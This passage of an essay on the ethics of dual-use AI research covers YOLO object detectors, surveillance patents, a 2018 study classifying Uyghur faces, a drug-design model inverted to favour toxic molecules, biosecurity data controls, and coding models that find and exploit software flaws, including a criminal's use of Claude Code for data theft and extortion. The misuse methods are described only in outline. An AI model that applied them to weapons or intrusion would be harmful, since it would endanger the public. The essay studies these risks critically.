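| YOLOv6 | 2022 | Meituan, a Chinese delivery company |
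| YOLOv7 | July 2022 | Wang, Bochkovskiy and Liao |
| YOLOv8 | January 2023 | Ultralytics |
| YOLOv9 | February 2024 | Wang, Yeh and Liao |
| YOLOv10 | May 2024 | Researchers at Tsinghua University |
| YOLO11 | September 2024 | Ultralytics |
| YOLOv12 | February 2025 | Tian, Ye and Doermann |
| YOLOv13 | June 2025 | Lei and colleagues |
| YOLO26 | January 2026 | Ultralytics |

Besides drawing boxes around objects, the later versions can perform tasks such as tracing each object's outline and estimating a person's pose, according to Ultralytics' *YOLOv8 vs YOLO26*. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Vina describes the 2026 release as the company's most advanced model, and Ultralytics has since opened a waiting list for YOLO27.

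The project went on without Redmon, and many people were able and willing to continue it. He and Farhadi had written in YOLOv3 that they took most of its ideas from other people.

His leaving may still have made a difference. Redmon's second version came 18 months after his first, and his third came 16 months after that. The fourth took 24 months. His absence may have delayed it by about half a year, or the new authors may have had their own reasons for taking longer, and one gap is too little evidence to tell. The number of versions since then is also a poor measure of progress, because anyone can name a detector YOLO. We can't do the subtraction that MacAskill did for Sophie, because nobody knows what Redmon would have built if he had stayed.

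We also can't tell from a list of releases whether he influenced other researchers. A doctoral student who chose a different topic because of his tweets would not appear on the list.

His departure could affect only his future work. Another review, also titled *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), describes YOLOv3 as still the most popular version of the series. If that is right, more people were using Redmon's last detector than any of its successors, six years after he released it. Others taking over doesn't reduce his responsibility for the three versions he made, just as Gardner's arms dealer couldn't defend his sale by pointing to other dealers.

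Redmon has since returned to the field. He is a research scientist at the institute Ai2, where he works on OlmoEarth, a set of models that analyse images of the Earth for environmental and humanitarian groups. In April 2026 he gave the first keynote at the AI for Peace workshop. His new work resembles what people recommended to him in 2020. Armies are also interested in images of the Earth, so his work is still dual-use, but he has chosen a purpose he can defend and users he wants to help.

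### From papers to surveillance patents

Redmon was reacting to what he had seen of his own work. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues examined the whole field in *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature, 2025), analysing more than 19,000 papers from a long-running computer vision conference and more than 23,000 patents that cite such papers. Their main finding, as summarised in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, is that most of this work focuses on detecting humans.

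Kalluri and colleagues also coded a small part of the material by hand. 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, reporting on an earlier version of the study, puts this subset at 100 papers and 100 patents citing those papers. In it, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about humans, according to Nature Asia. The researchers also noticed that papers often refer to people as "objects", which makes it harder for a reader to see that the method could be used to watch people. For example, "person" is one of the 80 kinds of object that YOLOv3 detects.

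The number of papers that contribute to surveillance technology grew more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, according to Briefly's *Surveillance-linked computer vision patents jump 5*. Computer vision also grew a great deal over that period, so the rise doesn't by itself mean that a larger share of research went into surveillance.

The percentages are also imprecise, because with samples of 100, chance alone could move them by six or seven points in either direction. All the sampled papers were cited by patents, and papers without patent citations may be different. "Data about humans" is a broad category too. It includes the data a car must extract to brake for pedestrians, which few people would call surveillance.

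A patent is only indirect evidence of use. It lets its owner stop others from using an invention, and many owners never build what they patent. An inventor may cite a paper as background without relying on it. But a police force can use a published method without anyone filing a patent, and CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature* points out that the research literature leaves out classified work and unpublished industry work. The patents could therefore overstate or understate how much surveillance the research supports.

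Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, studied 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They searched the sponsors' websites, news reports and six public databases for military or surveillance work, and found such ties for 44 per cent of the sponsors (29 per cent military and 15 per cent surveillance). About a third of the sponsors with ties did not advertise them.

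This evidence is indirect too. A large company counts as military if it has one documented military use among hundreds of products, and Garcia and Katirai say they cannot show that sponsorship causes research to become a weapon. In a more specific case they describe, a 2020 workshop on fairness in face recognition ran a competition, with 151 participants, to reduce errors linked to gender and skin colour. AnyVision, an Israeli surveillance company whose systems the authorities use on Palestinians, labelled the images and provided the prize money. Garcia and Katirai argue that a company watching Arab communities would naturally want face recognition that works well on them. A participant might have thought she was making the technology less harmful, but she could have learned a lot about who else wanted the result by looking up the sponsor.

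The studies are most useful as evidence of what researchers can foresee. They make it difficult for anyone now publishing on detecting people to say she never thought of surveillance, though she can't learn from them who will misuse her detector. She can ask how much her method would improve on what surveillance companies already have, and she may be well placed to answer.

### How language researchers see dual use

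Surveys of language researchers suggest that many recognise the problem but fewer act on it. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) ran an anonymous online survey for *Thorny Roses* from April to June 2022. Of the 256 participants, 48 completed it, mostly academics in Europe and North America.

Among these 48, 77 per cent considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. When Kaffee and colleagues asked what people did to prevent misuse of their work, the most common answer, from 31.8 per cent, was nothing. Another 22.7 per cent tried to choose tasks they thought were hard to misuse. Respondents mostly considered misuse while developing ideas or writing up, and less often after submitting a paper. Kaffee and colleagues find this unfortunate, because the potential harms are often clearer once the system is finished.

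Kaffee and colleagues also cite a broader 2022 survey of the field, in which 59 per cent of respondents agreed that it is unethical to build systems that people can easily misuse. This view is surprisingly strict for researchers in the field, since people can easily misuse most language models.

van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, sent a survey to a mailing list of 400 to 500 researchers in October 2024 and received 23 replies. Respondents named risks such as disinformation, scams and impersonation. Two of them did not see the point of asking. One called it "a ridiculous question" and compared the technology to matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink. van Miltenburg replied that academics have a privileged position in society and should ask how their work affects it. Trusilo and Danks's answer about hammers applies here as well.

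Neither sample is large or random. People who care about dual use are more likely to finish a survey about it, so these figures may make the field look more concerned than it is. The figures also come from language researchers, and computer vision researchers might answer differently.

Only 37.5 per cent of Kaffee and colleagues' respondents felt positive about the support their institutions gave them in preventing misuse, which suggests that indifference isn't the only reason for inaction.

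### The agency gap

Researchers may do little about misuse because there is little they can do, as *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency*, a paper for the workshop at which Redmon spoke, argues. Most efforts to deal with dual use try to make researchers more aware of it, but researchers often lack the institutional power to influence how others deploy their work. The paper uses the term "dual-use agency gap" for the mismatch between what people hold researchers responsible for and what researchers can control. It attributes this gap to "epistemic distance", the growing separation between where people do AI research and where others use it.

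Two complaints are mixed together here. The first, that researchers don't know where their work goes, is often true, but it partly depends on how hard they look. Redmon found out about the Army's drones, and anyone can look up a conference's sponsors. The second, that researchers couldn't change anything even if they knew, is harder to answer.

The usual reply is that researchers still control what they work on, who pays for it and what they release. Those who can choose their topic have real power, as Redmon's move to environmental work illustrates. In *Upstream Dual-Use*, a paper from the same meeting, Grasso traces the dual-use problem to choices about design, data and validation that people make long before anyone deploys a system. If that is even partly right, researchers make some of the important decisions.

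In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) advise researchers to refuse military money where they can and seek funding from civilian government grants, professional societies and foundations instead. They draw on a study by Widder and colleagues of US Department of Defense grant calls from 2007 to 2023. The study concluded that the label "basic research" gives scientists moral cover while still enlisting them in a military agenda. In some calls, for example, the department asked applicants to train students for the defence workforce.

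Refusing such money can be expensive. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia report that the potential value of the department's AI-related spending rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between 2022 and 2023, and made up 95 per cent of the federal total. Refusing also prevents less misuse than one might hope, because an army can download a published detector no matter who paid for it. It mainly changes the researcher's own relationship to the army. That relationship matters a good deal on Kutz's view, because taking the money can make the researcher a participant in the army's project.

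Researchers usually have the most control when they release their work, but they can make that decision only once. Before April 2018, Redmon could have published the YOLOv3 paper without the code, or offered the detector as a service and turned some customers away. Once he had put everything online, he no longer had these options. The agency gap was real from then on, but he had created much of it himself, and it would be odd if people could escape responsibility for a decision by pointing out that they can no longer reverse it.

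A defender of the agency gap could reply that even with full control over topic, funding and release, Redmon could not have kept fast object detection from armies. The eleven versions that followed are good evidence for this. But he still has to answer for his contribution to that outcome, even if he couldn't have prevented it. None of the 1,000 crews over Dresden could have stopped the firestorm either. A researcher can't fairly be blamed for not stopping a capability she had no power to stop, but she can still be asked why she helped to supply it.

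The gap is much wider for some people than for others. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia say that senior researchers and tenured professors may have substantial influence over funding, research agendas and partnerships, while people early in their careers work under tight constraints. They add that international students take extra risks if they protest. A doctoral student whose supervisor picks the topic, wins the grant and decides to publish the code has almost none of the control that the usual reply depends on. For researchers who cannot avoid military funding, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia suggest looking for ways to sabotage military agendas through collective direct action. This raises the same difficulty as copying Schindler, at least if the researchers take the money and hide what they are doing.

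Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, think individual effort will not be enough. They describe managing these risks as a collective action problem, which governments need to help solve by setting minimum standards for everyone. Until governments do, a careful researcher may fall behind a careless one and prevent very little. She can still press for rules that bind both of them, such as the NeurIPS requirement that Redmon was defending when he said he had stopped his research.

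## Drawing lines between similar capabilities in face analysis and drug design

Any standard that binds careful and careless researchers alike has to define where acceptable work ends. This is hard in AI because many capabilities rely on such similar methods that work on one provides most of what another needs. A program that finds people in a video needs only a little more work to follow one person from frame to frame, and a little more to follow her from one camera to the next. If a researcher builds one of these programs and refuses to build another, her colleagues may call her line arbitrary.

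### The argument from small steps

A critic can turn this complaint into an argument against drawing any line. Counting zebras in a national park is harmless. If one capability is acceptable, the argument goes, so is another that differs from it only slightly, because such a small difference can't turn right into wrong. Repeated often enough, this reasoning leads from counting zebras to accepting a camera that alerts the police whenever a member of a persecuted minority walks past.

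The same steps also work backwards. If we start by assuming that the camera is unacceptable, we can conclude that counting zebras is unacceptable too. We shouldn't trust an argument that supports opposite conclusions depending on where we start.

A difference too small to matter once can matter after many repetitions. Suppose 5 per cent of the uses of the first capability in a chain are repressive, and each step raises that share by two percentage points. After 40 steps the share is 5 + 40 × 2 = 85 per cent. Nobody can say at which step the work became wrong, but the two ends of the chain are still different, as with Nefsky's paint samples.

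The critic is right that any exact line will be somewhat arbitrary. Any reason a researcher gives for stopping at step 20 would apply almost as well at step 19 or 21. But she has a good reason to stop somewhere, because if she judges each step only by how it differs from the last, she will take all of them.

A line is more useful if many people share it. A posted limit of 70 miles an hour works better than asking everyone to drive reasonably, even if drivers disagree about whether 70 is the right number. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point about poison gas in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Enemies can follow a rule of no gas without negotiating, because any use breaks it. If the rule allowed some gas, they would have to agree on how much, where and when.

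Arbitrary lines also have drawbacks. Some harmless work falls on the wrong side, and people with bad aims can go right up to the line and say they have respected it. A clear line can still be in the wrong place. A ban on detectors that process more than 45 images a second would be easy to check, but it would hinder driverless cars as much as military drones.

### The 2018 study of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces

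In August 2018 a data-mining journal owned by the American publisher Wiley published "Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition" online. Four of its authors worked in China and the fifth, Wanquan Liu, worked at Curtin University in Australia. The study used more than 7,000 photographs of 300 students at Dalian Minzu University in northeastern China, according to the news site Coda Story. IPVM, an organisation that reports on video surveillance, writes in *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* that 100 of the students were Uyghur, 100 Tibetan and 100 Korean, and that all were photographed in ideal light.

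The researchers tested which parts of a face best reveal a person's ethnic group. A T-shaped region that includes the eyes, nose and mouth did best, with 78 per cent accuracy, compared with about a third for guessing.

By itself, this result would not help a police force much, because street cameras rarely get a well-lit picture of someone facing them. The study also compared three minorities, including Uyghurs and Koreans, only with one another. It left out the Han Chinese, who make up more than 90 per cent of the country's population, so its program can't yet pick Uyghurs out of a crowd in most Chinese cities.

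People objected because of how such research was likely to be used. The BBC's *Australia's Curtin University wants 'unethical' AI study retracted* reports that human rights groups believe China has detained more than a million Uyghurs in camps, though China denies mistreating them. IPVM reports that Chinese police widely use cameras that alert them when someone who looks Uyghur walks past. The researchers suggested that their work might help anthropologists, but they also expected face recognition to be very useful to border guards, customs officers and the police. Coda Story, which reported this, knew of no evidence that the police or surveillance companies had directly applied the study.

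In September 2019 four researchers asked Wiley to retract the paper. They objected to how people were likely to use the technology, not to the paper's method, according to the Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science*. Wiley answered that it was aware of the persecution of the Uyghurs, but the article was "about a specific technology and not an application of that technology". It also said that developers had designed face recognition mostly around white faces, and that the field gained from including other people.

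The point about white faces doesn't apply to this study, though it is a good reason to train face recognition systems on more varied photographs. The study itself found that the facial regions which best revealed ethnicity were not suitable for general face recognition. It produced a better way to sort people into ethnic groups, which does not help a phone recognise its Uyghur owner.

Wiley's distinction between a technology and its applications is also weak here. The journal's editor, Witold Pedrycz, had said that face recognition would have both positive and negative implications. This appeal to many uses works much better for YOLO than for a program whose only output is an ethnic group.

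Wiley did eventually act, but never on the grounds that the four researchers had given:

- In September 2020 it published an expression of concern about the study's data, as Kirsty Needham reported for Reuters.
- In 2021 Curtin University found that Liu had not shown that he had ethical approval or the students' informed consent. He had already left for a university in China. Curtin asked Wiley to retract the paper "multiple times", according to Times Higher Education.
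- In January 2022 Wiley removed Curtin's name from the paper. Its note, also titled *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), says that the authors did have approval from Dalian Minzu University. IPVM had found that the approval letter was dated two months after they submitted the study.
- In March 2024 the journal revised its expression of concern. The *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024) questions when the authors took the photographs. They had given the date as 2014, but images from the same set seem to appear in work from 2010 and 2012. The journal still did not retract the paper.

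Another journal, IEEE Access, did retract a different paper that used the same photographs. It said that the database no longer existed and that the authors had not answered when asked about consent.

Publishers seem to find it easier to enforce rules on consent than rules on purpose, perhaps because they can check for a consent form. But consent is the wrong place for the main line. If all 300 students had given informed consent, the results would have been just as useful against millions of other Uyghurs whom nobody had asked. The Prindle Institute's essay adds that the demand for consent undermines Wiley's defence. The students could give informed consent only if they knew how others might use the technology, so a publisher that insists on consent has already accepted that use matters.

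### From detecting objects to sorting people by ethnicity

The 2018 study lies towards one end of a scale that starts with programs like YOLO. Suppose we are worried about ethnic persecution.

| Capability | Range of good uses | Likely users | What a persecutor still has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | Very wide, from driverless cars to farming | Almost anyone with a camera | A way to follow people and find out who they are |
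| Tracking people | Wide, such as managing crowds in stations | Transport operators, shops, police, armies | A way to find out who they are |
| Face recognition | Narrower, such as unlocking phones and checking passports | Phone makers, border agencies, police | A list of people to look for |
| Classifying people by ethnicity | Very narrow, such as some anthropology | Mainly police and their suppliers | Only the decision to act |

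Face recognition has fewer good uses than the capabilities that precede it, but they are still substantial, while ethnic classification has almost none. The likely users also change between the two. A phone maker, for example, needs to know whether the right person is holding the phone but doesn't need to know her ethnic group.

A researcher who builds an ethnic classifier also makes what Lepora and Goodin would call a much more proximate contribution to the wrong than one who builds face recognition. To find someone with face recognition, the police need a photograph of her and presumably some reason for wanting her. With an ethnic classifier, they can pick out people about whom they know nothing else. Persecutors choose their victims by the same category that the classifier outputs, so hardly any further choices are needed before the wrong is done.

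The four capabilities therefore aren't equally far apart, and the widest gap is a sensible place to draw a line. Where the line falls depends on which misuse is the concern. The repressive state that wanted to jail protesters needed face recognition but didn't need to know their ethnicity. Someone mainly worried about that kind of repression has a reason to draw the line earlier, although she would have to give up many more good uses.

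The best argument for building an ethnic classifier is probably that it could help test other systems for bias. An auditor who wants to know whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes with Tibetans needs to know which faces in her sample are Tibetan. But she can usually ask the people in the sample, and their answers are more reliable than a program with an accuracy of 78 per cent.

A developer could probably adapt a good face recognition network to classify ethnicity without much trouble, because the network has already learned which features distinguish faces. So a researcher who stops at face recognition doesn't prevent others from building an ethnicity classifier, but she declines to do the remaining work herself and avoids producing a result whose main use is to sort people by ethnicity.

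Coda Story's report also contains a real example of small steps. In 2016 a Chinese biometrics conference published a paper on telling Uyghur faces from Han ones. In 2017 researchers at Xinjiang University described a face recognition database of at least 800 Uyghur and Kazakh volunteers. Anyone who compared the 2018 study only with this earlier work would have found little new to object to. A publisher that already had a rule against accepting ethnic classifiers could have refused the 2016 and 2018 papers. That rule would not have covered the database, which its makers wanted for testing face recognition algorithms.

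Outsiders can also check whether people keep to such a line. In 2019 Imperial College London was hosting a face recognition competition sponsored by DeepGlint, a company whose Chinese website advertised Uyghur recognition to the police. The organiser told Coda Story he hadn't known this, and the organisers later removed the company from the list of sponsors. They could judge DeepGlint by the product on its website, without guessing at its intentions.

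### A drug-design model that can seek toxicity

A chemist who designs drugs can't separate the good capability from the bad one in this way. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about the misuse of AI. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to test whether someone could misuse the company's model.

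The model normally favours molecules that might work as drugs and penalises predicted toxicity. Urbina and Ekins had it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, many of which it predicted would be more toxic than a known chemical weapon. Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

A model has to recognise poisons to avoid them. If it ranks molecules by toxicity, a chemist can use the ranking to find either the least toxic or the most toxic ones. The argument from small steps doesn't apply here, because no step separates the two capabilities. A company that refused to predict toxicity would also be less able to avoid it, and would discover that more of its drugs were dangerous only in later tests. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes a similar problem with models trained on biological data, where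 the same model may help to design a treatment or to make a virus more dangerous.

Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical boundary by running the program. They decided not to narrow down the list or test anything on it. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were exactly right to stop once they had demonstrated the threat. Urbina and Ekins published a commentary with two colleagues in 2022 and also briefed the White House. Publishing carried some risk because people with bad intentions could learn that the idea worked, but governments are unlikely to guard against a danger they don't know about.

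Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, doubted that the experiment showed as much as it seemed to. In past programmes, things that looked possible in theory often proved impossible in practice, and she thought regulation could be premature. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that producing so many candidates so easily could still speed up the work. Both points seem reasonable, because the model's list of predictions would remove one obstacle to an attack but leave others.

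If the capability has to stay, developers must restrict who can use it and how. Urbina and his colleagues proposed that developers check users' credentials before giving them access to models, data or code that people could easily misuse. Developers could also run a model as a hosted service and limit how many molecules each user can request.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, would add a filter that blocks molecules above some level of predicted toxicity, with an approval process for researchers who need them to develop countermeasures. They also want the service to record who asked for what. The exact level would be arbitrary, like a speed limit. The filter would also block some legitimate work, since many cancer drugs are toxic.

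These lines would not stop everyone. Urbina and Ekins used publicly available data and software, so other people could train their own models. Anderljung and Hazell accept this, but think it is still worth reducing the number of people who can do harm. They suspect that checks outside AI, such as requiring custom chemical manufacturers to screen orders, matter even more.

### What the rules for risky biology suggest

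Biologists began drawing lines around dangerous research long before AI developers did. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) ask what we can learn from the biologists' experience. Many biosecurity rules use lists of named pathogens. These rules are clear and easy to follow because a laboratory can look up whether an organism is on the list.

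Lists are also rigid. Biologists increasingly work with parts of organisms, so dangers can arise that aren't on any list. A list can also reassure people so much that they stop looking for new dangers. Expert panels have therefore long recommended asking what an experiment could lead to. A US policy from 2024 gives the highest priority to work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic, whichever pathogen the researchers start with.

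Pannu and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. Developers would test what a model can do before releasing it, starting with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. Pannu and colleagues would keep the lists for controlling who can obtain the organisms themselves.

The clearer a line between capabilities is, the less closely it may match the danger. In 2023 a US executive order required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ computing operations. Developers can easily tell whether a model exceeds that threshold, but a model trained with slightly fewer operations is no safer. Testing for dangerous abilities matches the risk more closely, but experts can disagree about what to test and how to read the results.

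The two could work together, with a crude numerical threshold determining which models someone has to examine and a test of abilities determining what happens next. But even a clear threshold only works while someone enforces it. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025, about fifteen months after it was issued, which ended the reporting requirement.

Developers of biological models have begun to leave dangerous data out of training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that people who can modify a released model may still be able to recover the missing abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests how hard it is to undo this filtering and calls the protection of openly released models an unsolved problem.

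Leaving data out of one model doesn't stop another developer from using it, so Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controls on the data themselves. They sort pathogen data into five levels by how much each type could contribute to dangerous abilities in a model trained on it. They argue that computers and code are now so widely available that data may be one of the best places left to intervene. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a meeting marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering.

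*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends setting risk thresholds in advance and linking them to measures such as tiered access, closer monitoring or limits on releasing a model's weights.

Much of this is still only proposed, and the evidence behind it is thin. In May 2025 Pannu and colleagues knew of no published outside assessment of the biosecurity risks of models trained on biological sequences or structures. The endorsement by 100 researchers is useful evidence that people in the field would accept a line around data, but it doesn't show how much misuse the line would prevent.

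### Comparing lines

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to compare restrictions. Nearly every attempt to stop misuse also hinders some good uses, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They assess it by multiplying two ratios:

trade-off = value ratio × targetedness ratio

The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from good uses. The targetedness ratio is the share of the harm that a restriction removes divided by the share of the benefit that it removes. (Anderljung and Hazell put it the other way up when they define it in words, but their equation and their argument both need it this way.) Multiplying the two gives

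trade-off = harm prevented ÷ benefit lost

A restriction that scores above 1 prevents more harm than the benefit it costs.

An outright ban that everyone obeyed would remove all of the harm and all of the benefit, so its targetedness ratio would be 1 and only the value ratio would matter. Suppose that classifying people by ethnicity does 20 times as much harm as good. A ban then scores 20 × 1 = 20, and a more precise restriction is unnecessary.

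Now suppose that a toxicity model has 1,000 honest users, each of whom gains one unit of benefit, and one user who would do 500 units of harm. The value ratio is 0.5, so a ban would cost twice as much benefit as the harm it prevented. But suppose that checking users' credentials has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the dangerous user and costs the others 4 per cent of their benefit. Then

targetedness ratio = 0.8 ÷ 0.04 = 20

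trade-off = 0.5 × 20 = 10

The check prevents 400 expected units of harm and reduces benefit by 40 units. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. But the example shows why restricting the capability itself can be right for ethnic classification and wrong for toxicity prediction.

Restrictions can't always target only the harmful use. Anderljung and Hazell discuss spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a message to trick a particular person into revealing a secret. Such a message can look like an ordinary marketing email, so a model that refused to write spear phishing messages would also have to refuse many marketing emails. They think restricting capabilities makes most sense when the harm is large, a targeted restriction is available and measures at later stages are not enough. Chemical weapons fit the first and last conditions well, because they can do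 severe harm and the damage is difficult to limit once someone has used them.

The formula doesn't show how to weigh small benefits to many people against a grave wrong to a few, and it assumes the restriction is in force. Someone deciding where to draw a line has to ask several more specific questions.

Refusing to classify people by ethnicity rules out few good uses. Refusing to build face recognition rules out many more, and refusing to detect objects would rule out nearly everything computer vision is good for. This is the clearest reason to treat the capabilities differently even though their methods are so similar.

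**How much extra help would a wrongdoer get?** It is better to ask this about a whole line of research than about a single paper, because papers on recognising Uyghurs could together help the police a good deal even if no single paper does. Taken alone, the 2018 study seems to have added surprisingly little, since it couldn't distinguish Uyghurs from the Han majority and companies were already selling systems that did. But researchers could make the same defence of each later paper, just as each of Glover's bandits could defend taking a single bean.

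A reviewer can check whether a program classifies faces by ethnic group, but not whether the researchers who built it had anthropology or policing in mind. A rule against research with repressive aims would therefore mostly catch people who admitted having them.

Others may not respect a line that one group draws. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their work on nuclear chain reactions secret, but a group in Paris published its results anyway, even though few people could do that research and most of them knew one another. Companies already sell Uyghur recognition software to the Chinese police, and an American publisher has much less chance of persuading those companies to respect a line than Szilard had with his colleagues.

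If such companies can supply everything the police want, a publisher's refusal prevents almost no harm. The refusal's score then falls towards zero, unless the good uses are just as easy to get elsewhere. This seriously weakens the case for refusal, but it shouldn't decide the matter by itself, because the least scrupulous people in a field would then set the limits for everyone else. The refusal would still keep the publisher's own reviewers and editors from improving the work. Like Gardner's arms dealer, a researcher who supplied the classifier would have to justify her own contribution, whatever other suppliers were doing.

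These questions can favour different lines. Checking who uses a toxicity model preserves most of its benefits, but anyone who trains a separate model can avoid the check. Leaving dangerous data out of training is easier to describe in public, and other developers can copy it. But it makes the model less useful to people who study viruses to treat disease, and it works only if the harmful ability comes from data that developers can identify. If a harmful skill develops as part of general ability, there may be no separate data to leave out.

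## Coding models that also find software flaws

The harmful skill of breaking into software appears to develop as part of general ability. AI companies train language models to write and repair code because programmers find that useful, and the same models become better at finding the mistakes that criminals exploit.

### Why repairing code and attacking it overlap

Suppose a clinic's booking program should show each patient only her own appointments, but sometimes shows her someone else's. To repair it, a programmer has to work out what the code does and find the circumstances in which that differs from what the clinic wanted. She also has to reproduce the mistake so she can check that her repair worked. A thief who wants patients' records needs to know much the same things. Security researchers call a mistake that outsiders can use against a program's owner a vulnerability, or a flaw.

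Urbina and Ekins had to change what their drug-design model rewarded before it would propose poisons. A coding model can help attackers without such a change, because they can use the same list of flaws that a programmer uses to fix the software.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, separates two abilities that an attacker needs: finding flaws and developing exploits, which are ways of using a flaw to make a program misbehave. Anthropic's models acquired these abilities at different times, which makes it easier to see where they came from.

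Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to find and exploit flaws. They attribute these abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

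Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described its Opus 4.6 model as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask the model for an exploit in the evening and have a working one by morning.

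This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. The word "explicitly" also leaves open the possibility that ordinary coding exercises contained security flaws. But the account fits the wider trend. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on one test of finding flaws rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tracked such abilities since 2023. It found that Mythos Preview was a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, and that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginners' tasks.

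Someone working on coding models in 2023 could reasonably have been unsure whether better models would also be able to find software flaws. By 2025, she could have learned from published tests that they could. In April 2026, Anthropic stated that general improvement is enough to produce this ability.

Models' ability to repair flaws has not kept pace with their ability to find them, although both come from general coding skill. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested how well two 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic could repair six serious and complex flaws. A repair counted as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't break anything else, and both models had a low success rate. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, but a repair that leaves even one way to exploit a flaw still lets an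 attacker in.

### What defenders have gained

One result that helped defenders was itself an attack. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is authentic, which its designers hoped would withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a weakness in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. It effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, the secret numbers that protect a signature. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸:

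2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million times less work

HAWK with larger keys was still impractical to attack, and nobody was using the scheme yet. Anthropic told the designers about the flaw in June and published the result in July. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers then withdrew the scheme. The finding was defensive because it came before anyone used HAWK and Anthropic reported it to the designers. If the US had already adopted HAWK, a hostile government that found the flaw could have kept it secret. The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, so a future attacker might not need to be one either.

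The results are less clear for software that people already use. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself and reported flaws to the people who maintain the code. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this search had produced 37,966 findings by 2 November 2026. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of them to maintainers, and its public register listed 217 as fixed.

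Models now find possible flaws faster than people can check them. By October, Anthropic had checked only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports Anthropic had sent him. He judged that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as minor.

The public register misses some of the benefit. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix quietly. In an early update on the project, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. But reporting a flaw protects nobody if the report goes unread, and maintainers still have to spend time on false alarms.

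### What criminals have done

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its product Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms. Claude Code was a general coding tool that many programmers used for ordinary work.

In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described an attacker with an exploit that the company believed AI had helped develop. The exploit targeted a previously unknown flaw, and Google had not seen such a case before. The attacker, a criminal group, planned to use it widely against a popular open-source administration tool, but the group's own mistakes probably interfered, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google told the tool's developers, who fixed the flaw. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) explains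 that Google's analysts inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included a made-up severity score for the flaw. That is reasonable evidence that a model was involved, but it doesn't show which company's employees worked on the model.

Google also counted 141 flaws that people disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reported for The Record. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google's analysts think attackers may mostly be using AI to exploit flaws that already have a fix, before everyone has installed it.

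### More flaws and a steady share

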